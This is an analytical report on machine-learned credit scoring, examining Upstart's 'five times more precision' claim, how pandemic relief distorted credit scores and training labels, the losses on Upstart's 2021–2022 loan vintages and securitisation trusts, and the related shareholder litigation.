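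The grades' advantage over FICO could also come from LendingClub's alternative data rather than from machine learning. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) separated the two effects for Upstart, using the company's records. It compared a traditional logistic regression, the same regression with Upstart's extra variables, and Upstart's own model. About two thirds of the improvement in AUC came from the extra data and one third from the more sophisticated model. One of the three researchers works at Upstart, and the split may be different at LendingClub, but the result suggests that a lender could get much of the advantage over FICO by adding better data to a traditional scorecard.

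### Upstart's claim of "five times more precision"

In August 2022 Upstart told investors that it expected revenue to fall by 25% from one quarter to the next. In *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), its chief executive, Dave Girouard, addressed whether the model had stopped working. He wrote that across almost two million loans the model had separated low-risk from high-risk borrowers with "five times more precision than FICO".

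The evidence was a table of annualised default rates for loans made from 2018 through 2021, which Upstart (2022) also included in an investor presentation. The rows below are Upstart's risk grades, and the columns are FICO scores.

| Upstart grade | 700 or above | 680–699 | 660–679 | 640–659 | 639 or below | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| B | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
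| C | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| D | 6.4% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| E− | 10.2% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Average | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% | 10.7% | |

This is good evidence that Upstart's grades carried information that FICO scores lacked. Within every FICO band, the default rate rises steeply from the safest grade to the riskiest. Among borrowers with scores of 700 or above, those in the riskiest grade defaulted about fifteen times as often as those in the safest. Within a grade, differences in FICO score matter much less, but they still matter. In the riskiest grade, 14.3% of borrowers with scores below 640 defaulted, compared with 10.4% of those in the next band up. A lender that charged both groups the same interest rate would misprice their loans.

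The figure of five is much less reliable. The default rate in Upstart's worst grade is about 16 times the rate in its best, while the rate in the lowest FICO band is about 3 times the rate in the highest. Dividing 16 by 3 gives roughly 5. The result depends heavily on the very low default rate in the safest group. If the A+ rate had been 1.0% instead of 0.7%, a difference that would hardly matter to a lender, "five times" would have become about four. It also depends on where Upstart drew the boundaries, since a narrower top FICO band, such as 780 and above, would presumably have had a lower default rate.

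*One Year Later*, a paper by Upstart executive Keltner, had earlier measured the same advantage in another way, using the share of borrowers who were late or had paused their payments in May 2020. That share differed by about 6 percentage points between Upstart's best and worst risk tiers and by about 1 point between the best and worst credit-score bands, so Keltner called the tiers six times more effective. This method compares differences rather than ratios. Applying it to the 2022 table gives a gap of 10.8 points for Upstart's grades and 7.1 for FICO, an advantage of about 1.5 times. Both calculations are arithmetically valid, but neither is a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Comparing the AUCs of the grades and of FICO on the same loans would be better.

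Upstart reported that its model's AUC had kept improving. But AUC also rises when a lender takes on a wider range of borrowers, and in the same presentation Upstart gave a shift in borrowers' risk as one reason for the higher defaults from late 2021. The improvement is convincing only if Upstart tested the old and new versions of the model on the same people.

Selection is a problem here too, because the table includes only people who received loans. Di Maggio and colleagues found that among Upstart's borrowers, differences in credit scores below 700 didn't predict default at all, although scores did predict default on credit cards and mortgages in general. They report the same finding for people Upstart rejected, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. However, Upstart's table, which covers more years, shows default rates rising from 4.5% to 10.7% as scores fall below 700.

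### Why four pooled years can't show calibration

The table shows that 6.1% of grade D loans defaulted per year, but it doesn't include Upstart's predictions, so a reader can't tell whether the company had expected 4% or 8%.

Adding the predictions to the table wouldn't be enough, because it pools four years. Suppose a model predicts 6% for a grade every year, and the actual rate is 3% in one year and 9% in the next. With equal numbers of loans in each year, the pooled rate is 6% and the model looks perfect, although it was wrong by three percentage points each year. An investor who bought only the second year's loans would have had 50% more defaults than the model predicted. Something similar happened at Upstart, where defaults ran about 50% below expectations in 2020 and rose sharply from late 2021.

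Pooling loans from different years can even exaggerate ranking accuracy. A grading system is useless if its "safe" and "risky" loans both default at 3% in a good year and 9% in a bad one. But if the lender makes 80% of its "safe" loans in the good year and 80% of its "risky" loans in the bad year, the pooled default rates are 4.2% and 7.8%, so the grades appear to separate borrowers. This effect couldn't produce a sixteenfold gap, but it could inflate one. A separate table for each year would remove it.

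In an earnings call transcript published by Upstart (2022), Girouard called the separation of high-risk and low-risk borrowers the "essential litmus test for model performance". He argued that the economy can raise or lower everyone's defaults and that no model can reliably forecast this. It's reasonable to judge a model separately from the economy, but an investor who receives too little interest to cover the defaults loses money however good the ranking was. Girouard also said on the call that the essential measure of credit performance was the actual return compared with the target, and that measure depends on calibration.

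### Tests by outside researchers

Researchers with no stake in a lender have found the same combination of steady ranking and poor calibration in loans made before the pandemic. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans.

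| Model | AUC on 2013 loans | AUC on 2016 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.653 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.622 |
| Boosted trees | 0.652 | 0.659 |

None of the models got worse at ranking borrowers. New models trained on 2016 loans beat the old ones by less than 0.02 in AUC, so there was little new to learn about which borrowers were riskier. But the old models' predicted default probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding a constant to each model's log-odds cut that error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

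A lender couldn't have made this correction when it issued the loans, because Shoeibi and colleagues chose the constant using the actual default rate for 2016. The data also include only loans that had already ended, so they include 2016 loans that defaulted early but omit similar loans whose borrowers were still paying. Some of the rise in defaults may therefore be an artefact. When the researchers checked their tests by planting artificial changes in the data, the tests clearly detected only large changes, and only for the random forest, so they could have missed smaller changes in who was risky.

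*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports a similar pattern for boosted trees retrained as each new year of data arrived. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years, but the best cutoff for separating likely defaulters from the rest changed from year to year. This suggests that the predicted probabilities were unstable, though comparing predicted and actual default rates would be a more direct test.

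Mortgages in 2020 are the main counterexample. Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, used records of about 539,000 US home loans from Freddie Mac, a company that buys and guarantees mortgages. For each year from 2008 to 2022, they trained five models on all earlier years and predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind. The models ranged from a linear one to boosted trees that allowed for unexplained differences between places and years. The five models had average AUCs between 0.76 and 0.78.

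Ranking accuracy stayed high through the 2008 financial crisis, when defaults were very common. In 2020 it fell considerably for all five models, then recovered in the following years. Kündig and Sigrist think lockdowns caused people to miss payments for different reasons than in normal times or in 2008. Payment pauses may also have contributed to the fall in accuracy, if the records counted paused payments as missed.

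This result shows that an economic shock can worsen a model's ranking of borrowers as well as change the number of defaults. AUCs fell for the more flexible models as well as the linear ones. The result doesn't contradict the LendingClub finding outright, because the loans and the definitions of default are different. LendingClub's figures also cover 21 months together, so the average could hide a few bad months in spring 2020.

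Calibration also suffered in 2020. After training on that year's spike in missed payments, all five models predicted excessively high losses in bad scenarios for 2021. The overestimate was largest for the two models designed to pick up changes over time, one linear and one built from boosted trees.

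## How payment relief and stimulus distorted the data

Freddie Mac's records may have counted paused mortgage payments as missed, but ordinary US credit files did not. Under the CARES Act, the March 2020 relief law, lenders had to report a loan in forbearance (an agreed suspension of payments) as "current" if the borrower was up to date when the forbearance began. If the borrower was already behind, the lender couldn't report the loan as falling further behind. According to JD Supra's summary of guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lenders had to apply these rules to the loan's reported status, and adding a forbearance comment to the file wasn't enough.

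The government also automatically paused payments on the federal student loans it held. Loans that were late but not yet in default went back to "current". According to the CFPB's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, credit files listed these loans as current and in repayment, with no sign of forbearance in the status. A model that used only the status couldn't distinguish someone who had paid every month from someone who had paid nothing for two years.

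Stimulus money also improved credit files, because people used it to pay down their credit cards. US card balances fell by more than $150 billion between February 2020 and April 2021, according to *FICO Score Credit Insights*, a 2025 report by FICO. Payment history makes up about 35% of a FICO score and amounts owed about 30%, so payment relief and stimulus together improved the two most important components.

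### Whose scores rose

The average FICO score rose from 706 in April 2019 to 716 in April 2021. In *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the improvement was concentrated among people with low scores and attributed it largely to forbearance. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) report in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* that the share of people with subprime scores (here, below 620) fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic.

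Some of the biggest credit score gains went to people who had been behind on student loans. Among those who were delinquent but not in default in 2019, the median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year, according to *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

Not all of the rise in credit scores was an artefact of reporting. Scores tend to recover as a missed payment gets older, and stimulus helped people whatever kind of loan they had. To account for this, Chava, Tookes and Zhang studied people who had missed student-loan payments in the two years before the pandemic. They matched those with federal loans to similar people with private loans, which the automatic pause didn't cover. *Did Student Loan Forbearance Push Distressed Borrowers Further into Debt?* (Levitt, 2023) describes their results. The federal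 borrowers' scores rose by nearly 70 points in the first year, and the researchers attributed 13.4 of those points to the pause. The total effect of relief was probably larger, since both groups received stimulus payments and could get forbearance on other debts.

### A 660 score stopped meaning what it had

When scores rise for some people and not others, every score band can become riskier even if nobody's risk has changed. Suppose 100 borrowers score between 600 and 649, half with a 16% chance of default and half with an 8% chance. Another 100 borrowers score between 650 and 699, all with a 4% chance. If relief raises the 8% group's scores by 50 points, the default rate rises by a third in both bands, from 12% to 16% in the lower band and from 4% to 5.3% in the upper.

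Driscoll and colleagues found something similar in credit cards. They calculated delinquency rates for the third quarter of 2023 twice, first grouping people by their scores a year earlier and then by their scores at the end of 2019. The subprime rate was 15.4% with the year-earlier scores and 9.5% with the 2019 scores. For scores between 620 and 719, the rates were 5.3% and 4.4%, respectively.

The delinquency rate on subprime car loans was also much higher when borrowers were grouped by recent credit scores rather than older ones, 15.2% against 10.4%, but the rate in the next score band hardly differed. Late subprime loans made up about 2.5% of all car-loan balances under both groupings. The subprime rate was higher mainly because people who kept paying had moved out of the group, and many of them presumably deserved their better scores.

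The most direct evidence on new loans comes from *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic*, published by the credit bureau TransUnion. It looked at people who borrowed in the third quarter of 2021 after recently moving up to a higher score range. They fell behind on personal loans and credit cards about as often as people with scores 25 points lower had before the pandemic. For car loans, the gap was 10 points. TransUnion sells lenders extra data for assessing such borrowers, so it had a reason to publicise the gap, but it also maintained that scores still ranked borrowers very well.

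In Upstart's data on defaults by FICO band, the average default rate rose by about a fifth with each 20-point step down from 700 to 640. By that rough guide, borrowers whose scores are inflated by 25 points would default about a quarter more often than their scores predict. That increase is enough to erase a lender's profit, but it is much smaller than the changes FICO measured. The table shows the share of existing accounts that became at least 90 days late in the year after scoring.

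| Year starting in April | Cards, scores 600–649 | Personal loans, scores 650–699 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| 2020 | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| 2024 | 12.0% | 5.5% |

At the same score, the rates more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. The figures cover all open accounts rather than a single vintage, though by April 2023 many of the personal loans would have dated from 2021 and 2022. Inflated scores can explain only part of the increase. The 2020 figures were low because relief was keeping borrowers from falling behind, and the 2023 figures also reflect inflation and whatever risks lenders had taken since. FICO describes the relationship between its score and defaults as "dynamic and not fixed".

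This error was in the inputs, so it could affect scorecards and machine-learned models alike. A scorecard that includes a credit score multiplies the inflated score by a fixed weight and produces a default probability that is too low. A learned model given the same score has the same bad information. It might do better if it also uses income or bank records, but stimulus distorted bank balances too.

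Looking at more than the credit score may have helped lenders. Chava, Tookes and Zhang found that federal borrowers took on more card and car debt than the comparison group but no more mortgage debt, and Tookes suggested that mortgage lenders look far beyond the credit score. However, *Debt Moratoria* (Dinerstein, Yannelis and Chen, 2024), which also compared borrowers with paused and unpaused loans, found that mortgage borrowing rose too.

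### Training on outcomes from 2020 and 2021

Relief also distorted the labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns from. Correcting every credit score would not fix this error. A model refitted on loans from 2020 and 2021 would have learned that risky borrowers usually repay.

Some of those labels were wrong. Suppose 20% of a risky group and 4% of a safe group run out of money, and forbearance covers 60% of the struggling borrowers in the risky group and 30% in the safe one. The recorded default rates are then 8% and 2.8%. The risky group still ranks as riskier, but it appears less than three times as likely to default, when the true ratio is five. Under the earlier pricing assumptions, a lender using the recorded rates would charge the risky group 12% interest. Without forbearance, it would need to charge 28.8% to break even, and at 12% it would lose about $1,340 on each $10,000 loan. A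 longer training window would reduce this error, because some of these borrowers would default after forbearance ended.

Other labels were correct but unrepresentative. A borrower who used a stimulus cheque to make the payments did repay, so data cleaning would not change that record. But the next borrower with the same credit file may not receive one.

Some outcomes were missing from the data altogether. A Federal Reserve (2022) note on car loans points out that lenders had cut back on loans to people with low credit scores. Some people who would have defaulted therefore never got a loan, which may partly explain why delinquency was so low.

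Early repayment results could have reassured a careful lender, but they were recorded under the same conditions that had raised borrowers' credit scores. TransUnion followed people in hardship programmes whose scores had risen in 2020 and who then opened new credit cards in the last quarter of that year. According to CUInsight's *18.7 million U.S. consumers in financial hardship programs*, after six months 4.8% of those who had left the programmes and 4.9% of those still in them were at least 30 days late, compared with 5.1% of people who had never been in one. Those six months ran into the spring of 2021, when the largest stimulus payments arrived.

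### From low defaults to a riskier pool

Together, the two errors suggest a loop in which relief lowers recorded defaults, lenders approve riskier people, and losses rise once the relief ends. The evidence for these links is uneven.

Good evidence shows that payment relief raised credit scores and reduced recorded defaults, and that these better records led to more credit, at least on credit cards. The Boston Fed's *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access* (2025) compared student borrowers whose recorded defaults the relief had erased with borrowers who had no recorded default. Among people with "good" scores before the pandemic, card limits rose about $2,300 more for those whose defaults were erased.

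Lenders also loosened their approvals more broadly, though not at first. Goodman and colleagues found that applicants with low scores were less successful in getting new credit in 2020, even though their credit files had improved. By late 2021, TransUnion said in a forecast that strong repayment had "restored lender confidence" and was encouraging lenders to serve riskier customers (CUInsight, *TransUnion forecasts originations to non-prime borrowers will continue to rise*). *The Role of FinTech in Unsecured Consumer Lending* (Nair and Beiseitov, 2023) reports that the number of personal loans to people with below-prime scores nearly doubled by early 2022. Some of this growth was recovery from the 2020 slump, and TransUnion expected personal loan volume in 2022 to be similar to that of 2019.

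Lenders kept expanding credit after delinquencies began to rise. Between the second quarters of 2021 and 2022, the share of card borrowers at least 90 days late rose from 0.95% to 1.57%, while the average credit line on a new card rose from $3,974 to $5,035, according to TransUnion's *Serious delinquencies normalizing to pre-pandemic levels*. Delinquency was still below its 2019 level of 1.72%, so a lender could easily have read the increase as a return to normal.

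The role of retrained models here is an inference. Nair and Beiseitov write that in March 2020 the machine-learning algorithms of fintech (technology-based) lenders couldn't give meaningful predictions, because the training data came from a period of growth. They interviewed lenders but don't present a test of this claim. If lenders believed it, they had a strong reason to refit their models on newer data, and the newest data came from the stimulus period. But lenders rarely disclose which loans a model was fitted to, and managers who saw very low defaults could also have loosened lending without a new model, by changing the rules by hand or lowering the cutoff on a ten-year-old scorecard.

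There is some evidence for the last link, from looser approvals to higher losses. Serious delinquencies on personal loans passed their pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2022 and reached rates last seen in 2014. Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022 also lost far more than forecast. But inflation was straining borrowers' finances at the same time, and it's impossible to tell from a rise in delinquency alone how much each cause contributed.

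Comparing federal with private student-loan borrowers better separates the effect of relief from that of inflation, because both groups faced the same inflation. Chava, Tookes and Zhang found that the federal borrowers' credit card debt grew by an extra 12% and their car debt by an extra 4.6%. About 16 months after the pause began, the federal borrowers started falling behind on these debts faster than the private borrowers, even though their student-loan payments hadn't yet resumed. This is good evidence that relief led some people into debts they couldn't sustain, but it doesn't show whether a model, a scorecard or a loan officer approved the borrowing.

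### Student-loan delinquencies return to the files

Payments on federal student loans resumed in October 2023, but credit files stayed distorted for another year because the government didn't report missed payments to the credit bureaus. The New York Fed's researchers estimated that in September 2024, 15.6% of student debt was more than 30 days late, involving 9.7 million borrowers. The official delinquency rate, which comes from credit files and counts only debt at least 90 days late, was below 1%.

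The official student loan delinquency rate jumped to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). More than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and those who had the highest scores lost the most.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
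|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 or above | 0.4 million | −177 |

Many federal student loan borrowers had been missing payments for months, but their credit scores collapsed only when reporting of late payments resumed. A model trained on files from 2021 to 2024 would also have had almost no examples of late federal student loans, and so little basis for estimating how much extra risk one implies. From 2025 it would have had to score millions of applicants who had one.

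Most borrowers who defaulted on federal student loans after the pandemic payment pause had not been behind on them before it. A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that about 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Only about a quarter of them had been behind on student loans in 2019. Nearly 30% had been paying on time then, and nearly half had no loan yet or no payment due.

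These defaults coincide with wider financial trouble. Of the new defaulters who had a credit card, 56% were behind on at least one by early 2026. Their average credit score had fallen from 567 to 476 between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. The New York Fed's researchers still expect limited damage to other lenders, because borrowers who are delinquent or in default on student loans hold only 2.7% of car-loan debt and 2% of card debt.

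By the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was at least 90 days late, but the rate at which loans were becoming seriously delinquent had fallen to 7.72% from 14.26%, according to Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*. FICO (2026) reports that the average FICO score was 714 in April 2026, two points lower than in April 2021. But over the year, scores had fallen by an average of 38 points for about 3.2 million people with a recent student-loan delinquency and risen by an average of 16 for 4.9 million with an older one. Another 7 million borrowers had been in SAVE, a repayment plan frozen by litigation, and few had resumed payments by May 2026. Any defaults among them would take at least nine months to appear.

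## Upstart's 2021 and 2022 loans: losses far above forecast

Upstart made about 1.3 million loans in 2021, roughly twice as many as in the previous three years combined. At the time, pandemic relief was still improving borrowers' credit files and holding down recorded defaults. Upstart later published its original target return and its updated expected return for each quarter's loans, and rating agencies tracked several of the loan pools. Few lenders have disclosed as much about how loans made with a machine-learned model performed in these years.

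### What Upstart said its model could do

Upstart's revenue rose 264% in 2021, to $849 million, according to its *2021 Annual Report*. The company wrote that AI allowed it to "more accurately quantify the true risk of a loan", and that more training data led to more approvals and lower interest rates at the same loss rate. In his letter to shareholders, Girouard described an economic downturn as a chance for the company's models to learn.

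A downturn provides useful data only once borrowers have started to miss payments. By then the lender has already set the interest rates on their loans, and whoever owns the loans bears the losses. Upstart didn't promise that its model would foresee a downturn, and it cautioned in the same annual report that it might not be able to adjust its models in time when the economy changed.

Much of the training data was also new. Upstart's reported total of repayment events grew from more than nine million in 2020 to more than 21.6 million by early 2022, so more than half of the records dated from the pandemic. For much of that period, stimulus and payment pauses were helping people keep up with their debts. The totals don't show how much weight the model gave to the newer records or whether Upstart corrected for the stimulus.

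Upstart itself held few of the loans. In 2021 banks kept 16% of them, mostly those of safer borrowers, and institutional investors bought 80%.

### Defaults rise and Upstart lowers its forecasts

On 9 May 2022 Upstart reported its first-quarter results and cut its revenue forecast for the year from about $1.4 billion to about $1.25 billion. Its share price fell by more than half the next day. Loans had also accumulated on Upstart's own books, though it had sold many of them before the announcement.

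On the *Q2 '22 Earnings Call* (2022), held on 8 August, Upstart reported that its fee revenue had fallen 18% from the previous quarter. It also withdrew its full-year forecast. Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, told analysts that most of the 2021 vintages would miss their return targets. He said delinquencies were rising on all kinds of unsecured credit, most steeply among riskier borrowers, who made up a large part of Upstart's customers. The executives blamed the fall in revenue mainly on lenders and investors cutting back their funding.

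Girouard attributed the earlier halving of defaults to stimulus and reduced spending. He said that from late 2021 defaults had returned to pre-pandemic levels and in some cases gone higher. In a presentation published the same day, Upstart called the increase "expected" and attributed most of it to a return to pre-stimulus default rates and a shift in borrowers' risk profiles.

These two causes can explain why defaults rose, but not why investors' returns fell below target. If Upstart had priced its 2021 loans for pre-pandemic default rates, investors would still have earned about the target return when defaults rose back to those rates. A shift towards riskier borrowers wouldn't have hurt returns either if it had been ordinary covariate shift, with the model predicting the extra risk and Upstart charging for it.

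So at least one other thing must have gone wrong. The model may have learned from the stimulus period to predict too few defaults, which is consistent with the large share of pandemic data in its training set. Or borrowers with the same characteristics may have become riskier than they were in 2019, which is consistent with rising prices and inflated credit scores. Upstart's published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

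### Twelve vintages above target and five below

In his August statement, Girouard wrote that institutional buyers had seen 12 quarterly vintages that would beat their targets and five that would fall short. He gave the period as 2018 to the end of 2021, which has only 16 quarters, but the presentation's table also includes the first quarter of 2022. Each cell below shows a vintage's target annual return, followed by the return Upstart expected in August 2022, both as percentages before fees.

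| Quarter | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.8 / 8.4 | 9.0 / 12.3 | 7.3 / 11.5 | 8.4 / 8.2 | 7.4 / 5.2 |
| Second | 8.4 / 9.0 | 8.1 / 12.4 | 9.3 / 13.5 | 7.7 / 5.0 | |
| Third | 8.7 / 10.2 | 7.6 / 11.7 | 9.7 / 13.0 | 7.7 / 3.5 | |
| Fourth | 8.9 / 11.3 | 7.4 / 11.3 | 9.1 / 11.1 | 7.5 / 3.3 | |

All 12 quarterly vintages from 2018 through 2020 beat their targets, and all five from the start of 2021 missed. The average error was about the same size in both periods, at 2.9 percentage points above target in the first and 2.7 below it in the second.

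These returns are the closest public measure of the model's calibration, since Upstart used its default estimates to set interest rates that would meet the target. Loans from the last quarter of 2021 returned 4.2 points less than the target. Because borrowers pay a fixed rate, this means that annual losses exceeded Upstart's allowance by roughly 4% of the outstanding balance. The figure is approximate because early repayments also affect returns. The error is large, given that even Upstart's second-riskiest grade had an average default rate of 6.1% a year.

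The loans that investors bought probably did worse than the table's figures, which cover all loans on the platform, including those that banks kept. Girouard wrote that all the vintages kept by banks were on course to meet or exceed their targets. If banks held 16% of the late-2021 loans and earned exactly their target, the other loans must have fallen about five points short of theirs.

Upstart emphasised a more flattering number, calculating that an investor who had put the same amount into every vintage could expect 9.8% a year, compared with a target of about 8%. A simple average of the expected returns in the table is 9.5%, and it reaches 9.8% only under the presentation's "optimistic" scenario. Upstart may have combined the vintages in some other way.

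The assumption of equal investment in every quarter is a bigger problem, because Upstart made about two thirds of its 2018–2021 loans in 2021, a bad year. Weighting the years by the number of loans gives an expected return of about 7.1%, below the average target of about 8%. The true figure is probably even lower, because lending grew during 2021 and loans from the later quarters did worst.

Girouard also compared the loans with an index of high-yield US corporate bonds, which had returned 2.9% a year over the same period. He wrote that even the underperforming vintages should beat the index. The returns Upstart considered most likely did, but in its "stress" scenario the loans from the third and fourth quarters of 2021 returned 2.6% and 2.3%. Beating the index would not show whether the default estimates were accurate.

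### The claim that nobody could have predicted the economy

Girouard's main defence was that "it's not realistic for our risk model to reliably predict major economic events". He wrote that the model was instead meant to react faster than others, use a consensus view of the future, and deliver the target return on average over a full credit cycle.

This is a reasonable account of what a credit model can do. Few people in early 2021 foresaw inflation of 9%, and a model that follows the consensus will share its errors. But the end of the stimulus was much easier to foresee, because Congress had set the September 2021 end date for the extra unemployment benefits six months in advance. Girouard described the resulting rise in defaults as expected. Yet the loans from the fourth quarter of 2021, which Upstart priced after the benefits had ended, had the lowest expected return.

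An average over a credit cycle also gives investors little assurance, because they choose when to buy. A fund that started buying in 2021 had no earlier gains to offset its losses.

Girouard wrote that the model was now "well calibrated to the current economic cycle", with conservative assumptions about the next two years. Datta said Upstart had calibrated it for an economy significantly worse than that of 2014 to 2019. The table slightly supports this, since the expected shortfall was smaller for the first quarter of 2022 than for the two quarters before. But those loans were only four to seven months old, so few defaults could yet have appeared as losses, and most of the 5.2% was still a forecast.

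The loans Upstart made in the following months would be the best test of the August claim. Upstart's presentation *Q1 2026 Earnings* (2026) doesn't include them. Its chart of returns starts with loans from the first quarter of 2023, so it also omits those from 2021 and early 2022. Every vintage shown returned at least 3.85 percentage points more than the yield on two-year US government bonds, but the chart doesn't compare returns with Upstart's own targets.

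As of June 2026, Upstart expected five later quarterly vintages of personal loans to miss their return targets, according to its corrected quarterly report, *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). These were the four vintages from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024, and the vintage from the last quarter of 2024. Upstart had therefore not permanently solved the calibration problem in August 2022, though the report doesn't give the size of these later misses.

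### The first trust of 2022

Rating agencies provide a separate record of the losses. When Upstart's loans are securitised, a trust holds them and issues notes. Morningstar DBRS (2024) reviewed five Upstart trusts in March 2024 and reported the worst results for the one named 2022-1.

| Upstart Securitization Trust 2022-1 | Share of original balance |
|---|---|
| Cumulative net loss DBRS first expected over the pool's life | 14.65% |
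| Cumulative net loss by February 2024 | 21.11% |
| Balance still outstanding in February 2024 | 38.25% |
| Cumulative net loss DBRS now expected | 33.75% |

The pool had already lost 1.4 times what DBRS had expected it to lose over its whole life, and more than a third of the original balance was still outstanding. The new forecast was 2.3 times the old one. To reach it, the trust would have to lose another 12.64% of the original balance, about a third of what borrowers still owed.

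The jump from 14.65% to 33.75% doesn't measure the error of Upstart's model, because both forecasts are DBRS's and neither source gives the default rate the model predicted for this pool. If the model had predicted losses of 30% and Upstart had charged enough interest to cover them, the error would have been entirely the rating agency's. The return figures make that unlikely, since even in August 2022 Upstart expected its early-2022 loans to miss their target return by 2.2 points. But those figures cover the whole platform, and the trust's loans may have been riskier than average.

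Rating agencies had previously overestimated losses. Upstart's pools from 2017 to 2019 lost about half of what the agency Kroll had predicted. If DBRS relied on how recent loans had performed when it first assessed the 2022-1 trust, the unusually low defaults of 2020 and early 2021 could have misled it much as they could have misled a learned model.

Losses on three of the 2021 trusts (2021-3, 2021-4 and 2021-5) were also running above DBRS's original forecasts, but DBRS judged that their remaining protection was enough to support the notes' ratings.

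### How investors were repaid in full despite the losses

DBRS turned out to be right about at least two of those trusts. In April 2026, KBRA (2026), formerly Kroll, reported that the 2021-4 trust had repaid all its rated notes, which had totalled $671 million at closing. A month later, in a second notice, KBRA (2026) reported the same for the 2021-5 trust's $522 million of notes. The 2021-2 trust had finished repaying its $412 million of notes in November 2025, according to KBRA (2025).

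Notes can be repaid in full even when losses are well above forecast, because noteholders have several kinds of protection. Suppose a trust holds $100 million of loans and issues only $88 million of notes. The extra $12 million of loans is called overcollateralisation. The borrowers also pay far more interest than the noteholders receive, and the trust can use the remainder, called excess spread, to cover losses. Trusts usually also keep some cash in a reserve account. Noteholders are paid first, and the owners of the trust's certificates receive whatever is left.

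The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and leave out the reserve account. Excess spread shrinks as losses grow because borrowers who default stop paying interest.

| Loans lost | Principal repaid | Excess spread | Paid to noteholders | Left for certificate holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 19 | 88 | 16 |
| 25 | 75 | 17 | 88 | 4 |
| 34 | 66 | 15 | 81 | 0 |

If losses were forecast at $15 million and reach $25 million, two thirds more, the noteholders are still paid in full, but the certificate holders get a quarter of what they expected. If losses reach $34 million, about 2.3 times the forecast, the noteholders are $7 million short, though holders of the highest class may still lose nothing.

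The 2021 trusts that repaid their notes resemble the middle row. On DBRS's 2024 forecast, the 2022-1 trust was heading towards the bottom row. It had used up its overcollateralisation and reserve account, and DBRS downgraded its Class B notes. Losses had also exceeded a limit in the deal, which stopped further payments to certificate holders. The downgrade did not mean that the notes had defaulted, and interest from the remaining loans could still have helped to repay them.

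Full repayment of those notes therefore shows that the protection was large enough, but it's poor evidence that anyone forecast the losses correctly. Certificate holders bore the cost of the error, as did investors who had bought whole loans from Upstart's platform and had no layer of protection beneath them.

Results were still mixed in 2026. In February that year KBRA reviewed 13 Upstart deals, raising some ratings and lowering others.

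### What Upstart's shareholders allege

Upstart's shareholders sued within days of the May 2022 results. Rosen Law Firm (2022) brought a proposed class action on behalf of everyone who had bought Upstart securities between 18 March 2021 and 9 May 2022.

According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, the plaintiffs in the suit filed on 13 May alleged that Upstart's model couldn't adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, which affect the price at which investors will buy loans. They alleged that this was reducing Upstart's conversion rate, the share of loan enquiries that end in a loan, that Upstart was likely to have to fund loans itself, and that it hid these problems from shareholders.

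These allegations concern a different failure from the missed return targets. Even a model that predicted defaults perfectly could set interest rates that investors no longer accept because their own funding costs have risen. Heavy losses on the 2021 loans wouldn't by themselves prove this part of the complaint.

The plaintiffs dropped this suit on 26 July 2022, and a related one began in Ohio the same day. In December the Ohio plaintiffs added new defendants, including Third Point, an investment firm that had owned about 20% of Upstart. *A Win for Investment Funds and Sponsors* (Mundiya, Hussein and colleagues, 2023) describes the expanded case from the point of view of Third Point's lawyers. The plaintiffs alleged that Upstart had misled investors about the superiority and reliability of its model and about demand for its loans, and that Third Point had sold its shares before the truth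 came out. They sought more than $2.2 billion in damages.

In September 2023 Judge Algenon Marbley dismissed part of the case. According to *Judge* (2023), a legal news report from Mealey's, he ruled that statements that the model had "magical" abilities and would "shine" in risky periods were puffery, too vague for an investor to rely on. But he let the plaintiffs sue over the statement that the model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems in such periods, because it was specific enough to verify. He also dismissed the claims against Third Point, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023).

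At that stage a US court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would violate the law, so the ruling did not find that the model had failed. The surviving claim is also about how the model compared with traditional lending. Upstart could have badly underestimated defaults in 2021 and still have approved more people at lower rates than a traditional lender, although rates too low for the risk would not be good evidence of a better model.

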